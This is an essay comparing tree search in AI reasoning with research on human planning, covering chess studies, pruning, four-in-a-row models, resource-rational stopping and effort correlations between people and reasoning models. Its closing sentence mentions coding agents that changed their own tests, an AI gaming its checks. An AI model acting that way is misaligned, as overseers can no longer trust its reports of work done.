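*Tree of Thoughts* likened tree search to slow, deliberate human thinking but did not test whether people search this way. Psychologists have studied the question mostly with board games and small planning puzzles, where the possible moves are fixed and easy to count. A common measure is planning depth, the number of moves a person looks ahead before acting. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from what people say, where they look or which moves they choose.

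### Chess players thinking aloud

Between 1938 and 1943, Adriaan de Groot showed chess players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. The strongest players were grandmasters, including two world champions. Masters chose better moves than weaker players but did not calculate deeper, although de Groot had expected them to do both (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978).

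Chess masters differed from weaker players in how quickly they noticed what mattered. By Adriaan de Groot's account, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Herbert Simon and his colleagues later developed this idea into a theory of pattern recognition. In their view, masters know so many typical arrangements of pieces that good moves occur to them at once, so they need little search.

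The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with one of the original positions and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. The players thought aloud for up to 30 minutes. The table shows averages, with depth in plies (a ply is one move by one player).

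| | Masters | Experts | Class A amateurs | Class B amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of a line | 5.0 plies | 4.6 plies | 3.7 plies | 2.9 plies |
| Positions examined | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Time before starting to calculate | 1.1 min | 2.3 min | 1.6 min | 4.2 min |

Stronger players looked further ahead on average, by about 0.6 plies for every 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players. (Someone rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the points.) But the differences in the number of positions examined were not statistically significant, and average depth explained only about 19 percent of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves. A Class A amateur produced the longest line, at 23 plies.

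Masters also considered the fewest first moves, as one would expect if they recognized the good ones early. Gobet concludes that the results partly support both theories and that search and pattern recognition should not be set against each other, as they usually are.

Search depth may also stop rising at the highest levels. Gobet cites an experiment by Pertti Saariluoma with a ten-minute limit, in which masters examined 52 positions to an average depth of 5.1 moves. An international master and a grandmaster, who both rank higher, examined only 23 positions to a depth of 3.6 moves. Two players are too few to settle the matter, and published estimates vary widely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classical studies that put the average for top players between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, but also one that found 13.8 for grandmasters.

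Some of the uncertainty comes from the think-aloud method. Players may consider a move too briefly to mention it, and masters may do this more often because they recognize so much at a glance.

### Giving up on a line after a large loss

A second approach is to design a task in which different ways of planning lead to different choices. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people move among six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a known number of points. Participants had to plan sequences of two to eight moves that would earn the highest total. On half the trials, they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any move carried out.

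Some moves incurred a large loss, which was 140 points for one group of participants, 100 for another and 70 for the third. Everything else was the same for all three groups. From one of the boxes, the two best three-move routes for the first group had these totals:

| Large loss | Route through the loss | Route around it |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 | −20 |
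| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 | −20 |

People in the first group could ignore everything beyond a large loss without losing any points, because an equally good route always avoided it. This shortcut is called pruning, and in a three-move problem it can save nearly half the work. Pruning lowered the scores of people in the other two groups, but they still did it. When the loss was 70, they managed to take the route through it in a three-move problem, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain that followed.

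People might also avoid such routes because they dislike losses more than they like gains. They may then reject a route even after looking at all of it, whereas people who prune stop before they reach the gain. Suppose that, when pruning, someone stops thinking ahead after 20 percent of ordinary moves but after 60 percent of large losses. They will reach the third move of an ordinary route 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but only 32 percent (0.4 × 0.8) if the first move is a large loss.

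Huys and colleagues compared mathematical models of the choices. A model that always examined every sequence to the end assigned the higher value to the move people chose 77 percent of the time. Adding a chance of stopping at each move improved the fit, and a separate chance of stopping after large losses improved it further, even when the models accounted for a dislike of losses. Giving each group its own settings did not improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity. The tendency to prune therefore seems to have been about as strong when it lost people points as when it did not, and the researchers describe it as a reflex. It was stronger in people with more symptoms of depression, although no one's symptoms reached a clinical level.

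The best model, which predicted 91 percent of choices, also included an attraction to boxes that had usually led to gains. Habit influenced some choices, even in a task that required planning. In one box, people with a single move left could win or lose 20 points, and about 40 percent of the time they chose the loss. That move led to a box from which they could often win 140 points, but this time they had no move left to do so.

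### A search model of four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game harder than most laboratory tasks but much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion (1.2 × 10¹⁶) unfinished positions.

Their model of a human player is a best-first search. It scores a position by counting simple features, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to complete the four, and adding them up with different weights. The researchers estimated these weights from each player's moves. The search then works like this:

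1. Score the positions that the available moves lead to. Suppose the best two score 2.3 and 1.8.
2. Look at the opponent's replies to the better move. If the strongest reply leaves a position worth only 0.3, lower the move's score from 2.3 to 0.3.
3. The other move, at 1.8, is now the best, so examine the replies to that one next.
4. Drop any move that scores far below the best one, and stop at random after some number of rounds.

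To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some features at each turn.

| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves in games between two people | 40 | 40.8% correct |
| Predicting a choice between two moves | 40 | 58.6% correct (50% by chance) |
| Predicting how long people take over a move | 40 | Average correlation 0.35 |
| Matching the squares people look at | 10 | Average correlation 0.54 |
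| Observers telling the model's play from human play | 30 | 55.4% correct |

They also compared it with 22 alternative models. To predict people's moves well, a model needed a score based on features, a tree search and a way of overlooking things.

In a further experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The weights they gave to features when scoring positions did not get closer to the ideal ones.

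Outside the laboratory, however, among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, both planning depth and the quality of scoring increased over their first 100 games. Their scoring had been worse to begin with. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that experts in chess or Go, where many important features are hard to notice, also owe part of their advantage to better scoring.

Searching deeper did not always help. When 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, their estimated search depth was roughly 0.6 moves greater at 20 seconds than at 5, but they played no better. According to the model, people with more time also overlooked more features, which canceled the benefit of the deeper search.

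*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places this work in the old dispute about whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from search. The work suggests one way the two may be connected. In a memory test with 38 people, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features the model uses to score positions. If they also recognize these features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

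### How much a good fit shows

The model puts most players' planning depth at four to six moves, which is more than players themselves report and more than some earlier studies found. This number describes the fitted model. To obtain it, researchers estimate ten settings from a person's moves, run the model with those settings ten times on each of 5,482 positions, and average the length of its best line (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*).

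The estimated planning depth depends on assumptions about the search. Because the model stops at random, it often keeps searching after its choice has become clear. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping once the decision was unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, but experts still planned deeper than novices. The researchers also note that noise builds up along a line of moves, so the model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely. The evidence for differences in depth between people is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact number of moves.

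Holton and colleagues used such differences to study brain damage, comparing ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The first group played worse, planned less deeply and overlooked more features. The groups were small, but the result fits long-standing observations that such patients have trouble planning in daily life.

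A model that predicts people's choices well can still miss much of what is predictable. To find out how much, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on moves from about 10.9 million games of four-in-a-row in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023). On new games, the best network gave the moves people made about 1.35 times the probability that the search model gave them (a geometric average). By studying positions where the two models' predictions differed, the researchers found three ways to improve the search model. One, a change in how it weights defense, closed about a tenth of the gap between the two models.

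The network predicted people's moves better than the search model did, even though it works directly from the board and doesn't build the tree that the search model attributes to people. Accurate predictions alone therefore cannot show which procedure a person used. Response times and eye movements are more direct evidence of search, but a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in response times.

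These experiments also use small tasks with complete rules, a fixed set of moves and a clear goal, so they don't test how people decide what their options are.

### Adjusting depth to the problem

If looking ahead takes effort, people should do less of it when a problem is easy. Eluchans and colleagues tested this with a phone game in which players trace a path through a grid to collect all the gems without visiting any point twice. Players had 60 seconds for each problem and earned more points for solving it faster. They could solve some problems by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and they had to plan a path through as many as eight gems.

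The researchers wrote eight versions of a planning program, which looked from one to eight gems ahead. They compared each version with the path that people traced before they first turned back. They recruited 160 people and analyzed the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems. In all eight groups of problems, which required looking from one to eight gems ahead, people best matched the version that looked only as far ahead as necessary.

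Some of this match follows from the design. A program that looks too few gems ahead cannot solve the problem, so whenever a person solves it without turning back, the shallow versions fit badly. The easy problems are more informative, because people did not behave like the deeper planners on them. But the result doesn't show how people knew the right depth before they started. They may have planned a little, noticed a dead end and planned further, all before their first move. The whole grid was also visible, so they may have seen some paths without imagining them gem by gem.

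Beginners at a game seem to look ahead very little. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or adapted 121 board games related to tic-tac-toe, with different board sizes and rules for winning. Over 1,000 people took part in their experiments. In one, 238 people read the rules of a game and, without playing it, estimated how likely it was to end in a draw and, if it didn't, how likely the first player was to win.

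The two estimates give an expected payoff for the first player, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If someone expects draws in 20 percent of games and thinks the first player will win 60 percent of the rest, the expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16.

Collins and colleagues propose a model that simulates about six complete games and averages the results. Each simulated player looks only one step ahead and chooses moves based on whether they help its own line or block the opponent's. They compared this model with versions whose players look further ahead or move more randomly. The table shows how much of the variation in people's estimates each model explained.

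| How the imagined players choose moves | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| At random | 47% |
| One step ahead | 81% |
| About five steps ahead, with a more sophisticated score | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |

Estimates from half of the participants explained 82 percent of the variation in the other half's estimates, so the one-step model did about as well as any model could. The third model differs from the second in two ways, but increasing only the depth also made the fit worse. For the 78 games with a known ideal payoff, people's estimates explained 62 percent of the variation in that payoff, so shallow thinking was enough to judge most games reasonably well.

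The model looks only one step ahead when it chooses each move, but it can simulate a game to the end. This is similar to estimating a state's value from a few rollouts with a low-compute policy. Collins and colleagues report that the same one-step player also generally captures how beginners choose moves in their first game and how they expect other beginners to play.

This result does not directly contradict the finding that people look four to six moves ahead in four-in-a-row. Guessing whether an unfamiliar game is fair is a different task from choosing a move in a game you have already played several times, and the two models use different definitions and measures of search.

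### When another step of thought is worth its cost

The resource-rational account offers a single explanation for pruning, shallow planning and changes in depth. It treats thinking as a series of small decisions. At each point, a person should take the mental step with the greatest expected benefit, as long as that benefit outweighs the time and effort required. If no step is worthwhile, the person should stop thinking and act.

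Suppose someone is choosing between two routes. Route A is certain to be worth 10 points. Route B has a 25 percent chance of being worth 14 and a 75 percent chance of being worth 6, for an average of 8. Without further thought, the person should take A and get 10. Thinking one step further would reveal what B is worth. A quarter of the time, the person would then switch to B and get 14, and otherwise they would stay with A. The expected result is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11, so the extra step is worth 1 point.

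If examining B deducts 0.5 points, the person should do it, but if it deducts 1.5, the person should choose A immediately. The benefit also depends on how much A is worth. If A were worth 13, examining B would gain only 0.25 points on average. If A were worth 15, it would gain nothing, because nothing the person could learn about B would change the decision.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, turned this idea into a rule for growing a tree. Their imagined planner looks a few steps ahead and then relies on habit, meaning the average reward that it remembers from similar situations, to estimate what comes after. These estimates are uncertain. If they follow a normal distribution, examining an option that is not currently the best has an expected benefit of

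s · [φ(z) − z · (1 − Φ(z))], where z = gap / s

The gap is how far the option is behind the best one, and s is the standard deviation of the change that another step of thought might make to the option's estimated value. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The table shows the benefit for an option that is 2 points behind.

| Likely change in the estimate (s) | Expected benefit |
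|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.79 |

If examining an option means giving up 0.5 points, only the last option is worth examining. Sezener and colleagues set this amount to what the planner could have earned in the same time. A person who usually earns 0.1 points per second and needs five seconds for a mental step gives up 0.5 points by taking it. Under this rule, people should plan less when time becomes more valuable, which agrees with the shallower search that van Opheusden and colleagues found under time pressure. They should also plan less as experience makes their habits more accurate.

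Sezener and colleagues' rule can also explain some pruning. A large loss puts a route so far behind the others that a closer look is unlikely to make it the best. But this does not fully explain the results of Huys and colleagues, whose participants kept pruning even when it lost them points. In the 70-point version of their task, the large loss was followed by a small loss and then by the gain of 140. A planner that judges one further step at a time may stop before reaching the gain, unless it already values the next box highly out of habit. Sezener and colleagues tested their rule in simulations and compared it with known patterns of behavior, but they did not run a new experiment with people.

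The same reasoning applies to how many options to consider. A planner with enough effort for 14 mental steps could examine 14 first moves, or two options at each point for three moves ahead (2 + 4 + 8 = 14). In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) calculated that the best use of a limited budget in large trees is, in most conditions, to consider only about two options at each point and look far ahead. Broad search was better when good outcomes were rare and the budget was small, but often only slightly. This mathematical result is about an ideal planner that must divide up its effort before it learns anything. It shows why a narrow search can be sensible, but it doesn't show that people search this way.

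Van Opheusden and colleagues note that people decide when to stop looking ahead more strategically than the researchers' model does, and come close to the ideal. Experiments can make such decisions visible by covering the rewards on a small map and having people click on a place to reveal its reward before they choose a route. Each click stands for one mental step, and a delay of a few seconds represents the effort of that step.

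In these experiments, people mostly explored whichever route looked best so far, and they tended to stop once it was clearly ahead of the next best. They also adapted to the map. When the large rewards and losses were at the start of each route, they compared the first stops. When these were at the end, they followed one route all the way before trying another.

People did not follow the ideal rule exactly. They gave too little weight to how far ahead the best route was, and they preferred to work forward from the start even when they could have learned just as much in a different order. Clicking may change how people plan, because the revealed rewards stay on the screen and don't have to be remembered.

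## Where tree search and human deliberation differ

When people deliberate, they look ahead, but they also simplify problems, break them into parts and change their minds about what they want.

The table compares tree search and human deliberation part by part and classifies each difference. A difference of degree means both do the same kind of thing to different extents. A difference of current design means most existing search programs lack something developers could add. A difference of principle would remain even in the best possible search program.

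| Part | Tree search over reasoning steps | People | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is represented | The whole problem and every step so far | Often a simplified version that suits the purpose | Current design |
| Where options come from | Samples from the policy | Recognition, and constraints worked out for the problem at hand | Degree for recognition, current design for constraints |
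| How options are judged | Usually by a number | By impressions and habits, but also by reasons | Current design |
| How much is examined | Dozens to thousands of states | Usually dozens at most | Degree |
| When to stop | At a preset budget or score | Roughly when more thought no longer seems worth the time | Current design |
| Whether the aim can change | Not during a search | Yes | Principle for a single search, current design for a larger system |

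### Changing the problem before searching it

A classic puzzle shows how much the description of a problem matters. Removing two opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each covers two neighboring squares? A search that only places dominoes could take a very long time to try the arrangements, and it would never find the following argument. Opposite corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color remain and only 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board.

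Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify a problem before or while they plan. They define the value of a simplified version c as

value(c) = U(plan made with c) − number of details in c

where U measures how well the plan works in the real task. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and each move costs 1 point. A plan that ignores all of them runs into obstacle A and takes 20 moves, while a plan that takes only A into account needs 12. If the other six don't affect the route, the values are −20 for ignoring everything, −12 − 1 = −13 for considering only A, and −12 − 7 = −19 for considering all seven. The planner should therefore think about A and ignore the rest.

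In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted which obstacles they noticed. In a stricter test with 78 people, some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best route. Participants later saw two possible obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

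People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or passed it. To check this, Ho and colleagues had one new group view the same patterns without planning and another follow a marked route. After they controlled for both groups' answers, the model still helped explain what the planners remembered. It also predicted which hidden obstacles people chose to reveal with the mouse while planning.

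A heuristic search over the full maze could produce similar results, since people would notice the obstacles their search ran into. Ho and colleagues included this explanation among ten alternatives to their own model. On each of the nine measures, their model added predictive power, and removing it worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor, with at most one exception. This is good evidence that people simplify the maze, but they may also search within the simplified version.

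The experiments don't show how people find a good simplification. To calculate its predictions, the researchers' program planned with every possible subset of obstacles, making 128 plans for seven obstacles. That is far more work than planning once with all seven, and Ho and colleagues do not claim that people do it.

Dividing a task also reduces planning. Suppose every state has five choices and the goal is ten steps away. There are 5¹⁰ paths of that length, or about 9.8 million. If the planner knows a place halfway along a good route, it can plan two stretches of five steps, with 5⁵ paths each, or 6,250 in all. This reduction depends on a good halfway point, because a bad one can make the route longer or the goal unreachable.

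Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, calculated which subgoals save the most work on average. In one simulated grid, a single subgoal cut the number of states visited from 49 to 26 for breadth-first search and from 28 to 13 for A*.

Correa and colleagues compared their model with earlier experiments by Solway and colleagues, in which people learned networks of connected locations. In one experiment, people recognized more quickly that a location was on the best route if it was a bottleneck, the only link between two regions. The model reproduced this result. In another experiment, people overwhelmingly put a "bus stop" at a bottleneck, although by the model's calculations no subgoal saved any work in that network. Correa and colleagues suggest that choosing a bus stop may involve something other than planning.

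Machines can divide tasks too. Aristotle breaks an informal proof into lemmas before it searches for formal proofs of them. A language model can also propose a new description of a problem as a reasoning step, if the program allows such steps. However, the evaluator has to score the new description well. Coloring the squares of the board puts no dominoes in place, so an evaluator that scores steps by visible progress may give this one a low score.

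### Finding a move by stacking constraints

Rumors that OpenAI was combining search with a language model prompted a chess player to write *Reasoning is not search*, an online post about one of the player's own games. The player was behind in material and short of time, but had two pieces aimed at the pawn in front of the white king. The post describes finding the winning moves in this way:

1. White was about to close the line to the king with a bishop, so the attack had to start immediately. The player had to move a rook that blocked the player's own bishop.
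2. Most rook moves let White give check with the queen and then close the line anyway. Only three prevented this, and one of those let White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop. The player chose another and sacrificed the rook.
3. The second rook could now move aside and uncover a check from the bishop, but White could usually block it by advancing a pawn. The rook therefore captured that pawn first.
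4. White could then block with a rook, protected by the queen. Only one move cut the queen off from that square, and it led to checkmate.

According to the player, this involved very little tree search, even though chess is well suited to it. Most of the thinking went into finding conditions the next move had to meet, until hardly any candidate moves were left. The post adds that these conditions can come from outside the board, for example from the clock or the opponent's style.

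A reader replied that chess programs also avoid most of the tree. In alpha-beta pruning, a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds an opponent's response that makes the move no better than one it has already examined. If the program tries the best moves first, it searches only a small fraction of the tree.

Good move ordering greatly reduces the number of positions a search must examine. With 35 legal moves per position, looking four plies ahead gives about 1.5 million final positions. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect ordering examines only 2,449 of them and reaches the same result, but this is still far more than the 58 positions that masters examined on average in Gobet's experiment.

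The player answered that people narrow the search with structure that is specific to the problem and may be entirely new. Chess programs rely on structure present in every game and still search orders of magnitude more than people do.

The chess example supports only part of this argument. The player found each condition by imagining White's replies, so he or she did look ahead, though in short stretches. The example is also one person's account, given after the game. The post cites a textbook as saying that general constraint-solving programs can handle far larger problems than general search programs. But constraint solvers usually search too. They try a value, remove the options it rules out, and backtrack if none are left.

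In the Game of 24, a simpler example, a person given 4, 9, 10 and 13 might notice that 4 × 6 = 24 and then look for a way to make 6 from the other three numbers, such as 9 + 10 − 13. In *Tree of Thoughts*, each step had to combine two numbers, so the policy could not write "I need a 6" as a step. A less restrictive program could allow it, and reasoning models can write such conditions in their chains of thought. Tree search can therefore use problem-specific constraints, although some implementations do not.

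### What experts notice before they calculate

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that chess experts first zero in on a promising area of the board and only then count out moves. A review in The New York Review of Books describes zeroing in as a problem "organizing itself" around a promising approach. It also describes what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, a dim awareness that some ill-defined factor matters. Dreyfus thought these abilities were essential to solving problems and that no computer program could reproduce them.

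Dreyfus's description of experts fits later evidence that chess masters recognize good moves early. His claim about computers is weaker. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert objected that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none could.

Learned policies later provided a concrete answer that resembles zeroing in, at least in its effect. AlphaZero's policy gives every legal move a probability before the search explores the positions that follow, and nobody has to write down which features of the position matter.

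AlphaZero's policy outputs probabilities for individual moves, while Dreyfus described people noticing an area or an approach, which can suggest several moves and a reason for them. A language model comes closer to this, since it can write "look at the pawn in front of the king" before it proposes a move. Both kinds of policy depend on training, as human experts depend on experience, and can misdirect the search in unfamiliar situations. KataGo, for example, overlooked ring attacks that people can handle easily.

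### Scores, reasons and the number of states

The chess player rejected a rook move because White could block the check with a pawn, and that reason suggested removing the pawn next. A score of 0.2 would have ruled out the move without suggesting what to do instead. Most tree searches pass only scores between branches, so the policy may repeat a mistake in one branch that the evaluator has already scored low in another.

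This difference comes from current design. Cheng and colleagues drew on human reflection to develop PRISM-MCTS, which already shares text between branches. Evaluators can also write critiques instead of only giving scores.

People don't always judge by reasons either. In an experiment by Huys and colleagues, participants kept avoiding routes with large losses even when this lowered their total winnings. So people, like learned evaluators, can discard a good path because it starts badly.

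The number of states examined is a poor test of whether people and programs think alike, because it varies so much among both. The tree searches for mathematics that Wei and colleagues surveyed typically use 16 to 128 rollouts, which is much closer to the number of positions a chess master examines than to the millions AlphaZero examines. But a rollout can contain a whole solution, while a position a person considers may be only one move away from the previous one.

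### When to stop

A simple tree search uses the same amount of computation on every problem or stops when a score passes a threshold. People adjust how long they think more flexibly. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where further calculation was more beneficial, and this relationship was stronger in better players. The study measured thinking time, so it doesn't show what players did during it.

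A search program could use a similar rule, for example by estimating whether another rollout is likely to change its choice and weighing the benefit against the computation required. This estimate would have its own errors. If the evaluator assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the estimated benefit of continuing will be small.

Reasoning models end their own chains of thought, but not always efficiently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 often rechecks its work several times after reaching the right answer. Some of this checking may be worthwhile, since the model has no outside confirmation that its answer is right.

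### Similar effort does not show a similar process

In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT found that problems that take people longer also tend to make reasoning models write more. Their published study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared people's response times with the number of tokens in the models' chains of thought across seven kinds of reasoning. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. Both found visual puzzles hardest, in which one has to infer how colored grids change and apply the same change to a new grid.

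*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which extends the comparison to content moderation dilemmas, reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between the time people took and the length of the model's reasoning within individual kinds of problem. For DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation was 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. When effort was averaged for each of the seven kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure is based on only seven data points.

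Several things could make people and models slow down on the same problems, including the length of the question. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested how people and models choose between explanations, question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. After removing the effect of length, the study still found a highly significant relationship for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so length doesn't explain everything.

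Even a perfect correlation would not show which procedure was used. Suppose one person works out 6 × 4 by adding 6 four times, and another by counting the dots in a grid with six columns and four rows. Both will take longer over 9 × 8, although their methods differ, because many methods need more work on harder problems.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a debate about how to interpret the correlation. Vankov and colleagues had found long chains of thought even for 2 + 2 and suspected that models had learned to be wordy. Dujmović argued that similar behavior in two systems does not establish a shared mechanism. In reply, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a real regularity but did not claim it shows that people and models use the same algorithm.

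Hu and Wang's own results are evidence that wordiness alone doesn't explain the correlation between how much models write and how long people take to respond. In 47 of 48 comparisons, two OpenAI models wrote more for the harder kind of arithmetic problem, such as adding three numbers instead of two. Changing the models' effort setting from low to high left the correlation practically unchanged, but this was a weak test because the setting also had little effect on how much the models wrote.

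They also cite an earlier study of models trained to imitate the reasoning chains of stronger models. The imitators still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. Text can therefore look like careful reasoning without closely tracking human effort.

Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem shows a clearer difference. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalyzed de Varda and colleagues' data and found that people who solved a visual puzzle spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed. Some people who failed apparently gave up early, while others worked for a long time. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79.

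The models showed the opposite pattern. Their failed chains were on average about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. This figure mixes easy and hard puzzles, but a clear difference between people and models remained when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. Failed chains also contained more words like "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang accounted for chain length.

The result was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for problems about relations between things. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, successful attempts at these problems tended to be longer in both groups, and each model made only five to eight errors. The data also contained only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison relies on differences between models and doesn't show how one model would behave over repeated attempts.

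One plausible reason for the difference is that people give up when success seems unlikely, whereas training that rewards only right answers does little to make a model stop early.

Some similarities between people and models may come from how they represent a problem. *Reason to Play* (2026) compared reasoning models with people learning games and found similarities in behavior and a match with brain activity. Its tests indicate that this match reflects how the models represent the state of the game, not their planning or reasoning.

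These studies all examined reasoning models without an external tree search. When a separate program controls the search, its settings largely determine the amount of computation. A program that always samples 32 solutions will sample 32 for both 2 + 2 and an Olympiad problem, although each Olympiad solution may be longer.

### Deliberating about the aim

The comparisons so far all had a fixed aim, such as winning a game, leaving a maze or finding the right answer. But people also deliberate about what they want. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that practical deliberation is about ends, not just means. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Henry Richardson argued that people can rationally establish ends, make them more specific and reconcile them with one another. His account also covers ultimate ends, which people value only for their own sake. In *Ends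 in deliberation* (2012), he defends the view that deliberation can concern ends against the objection that its scope is too narrow.

Suppose someone looks for the cheapest flight to a friend's wedding and learns that it lands after the ceremony. They will probably decide that arriving on time matters more than the price. They may then ask whether they want to go for the day or spend a week with old friends. Searching for a flight has helped them work out what they want from the trip.

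A tree search over flights ranks them by a fixed score. If that score depends only on price, the search picks the late flight because it is cheapest, and a larger search will only find a cheaper one.

Search over text is more flexible because a reasoning step can restate the task. The policy might write, "The traveler needs to arrive before the ceremony, so rule out later flights," and later steps would then follow the new aim. But the search will keep this branch only if it scores high enough with the evaluator, whose standard stays the same throughout the search. An evaluator trained to favor low prices may give the branch a low score, while one trained on people's judgments of helpful advice may give it a high one.

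A larger system could also change the evaluator, for example by asking the traveler what matters or by having another program revise the score. The new search would then have a different aim. So the difference is one of principle only for a single search with a fixed score. The larger system may still need a standard for deciding whether to revise the score, but people may need one too. On Richardson's account, they can judge one end partly by how it fits with their others.

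The philosophical argument shows that finding the highest-scoring path is only part of what people mean by deliberation, but it doesn't prove that machines cannot deliberate about ends.

A program that can change its goal could replace a hard goal with an easy one, much as the coding agents changed their own tests, so this ability is not always an advantage.
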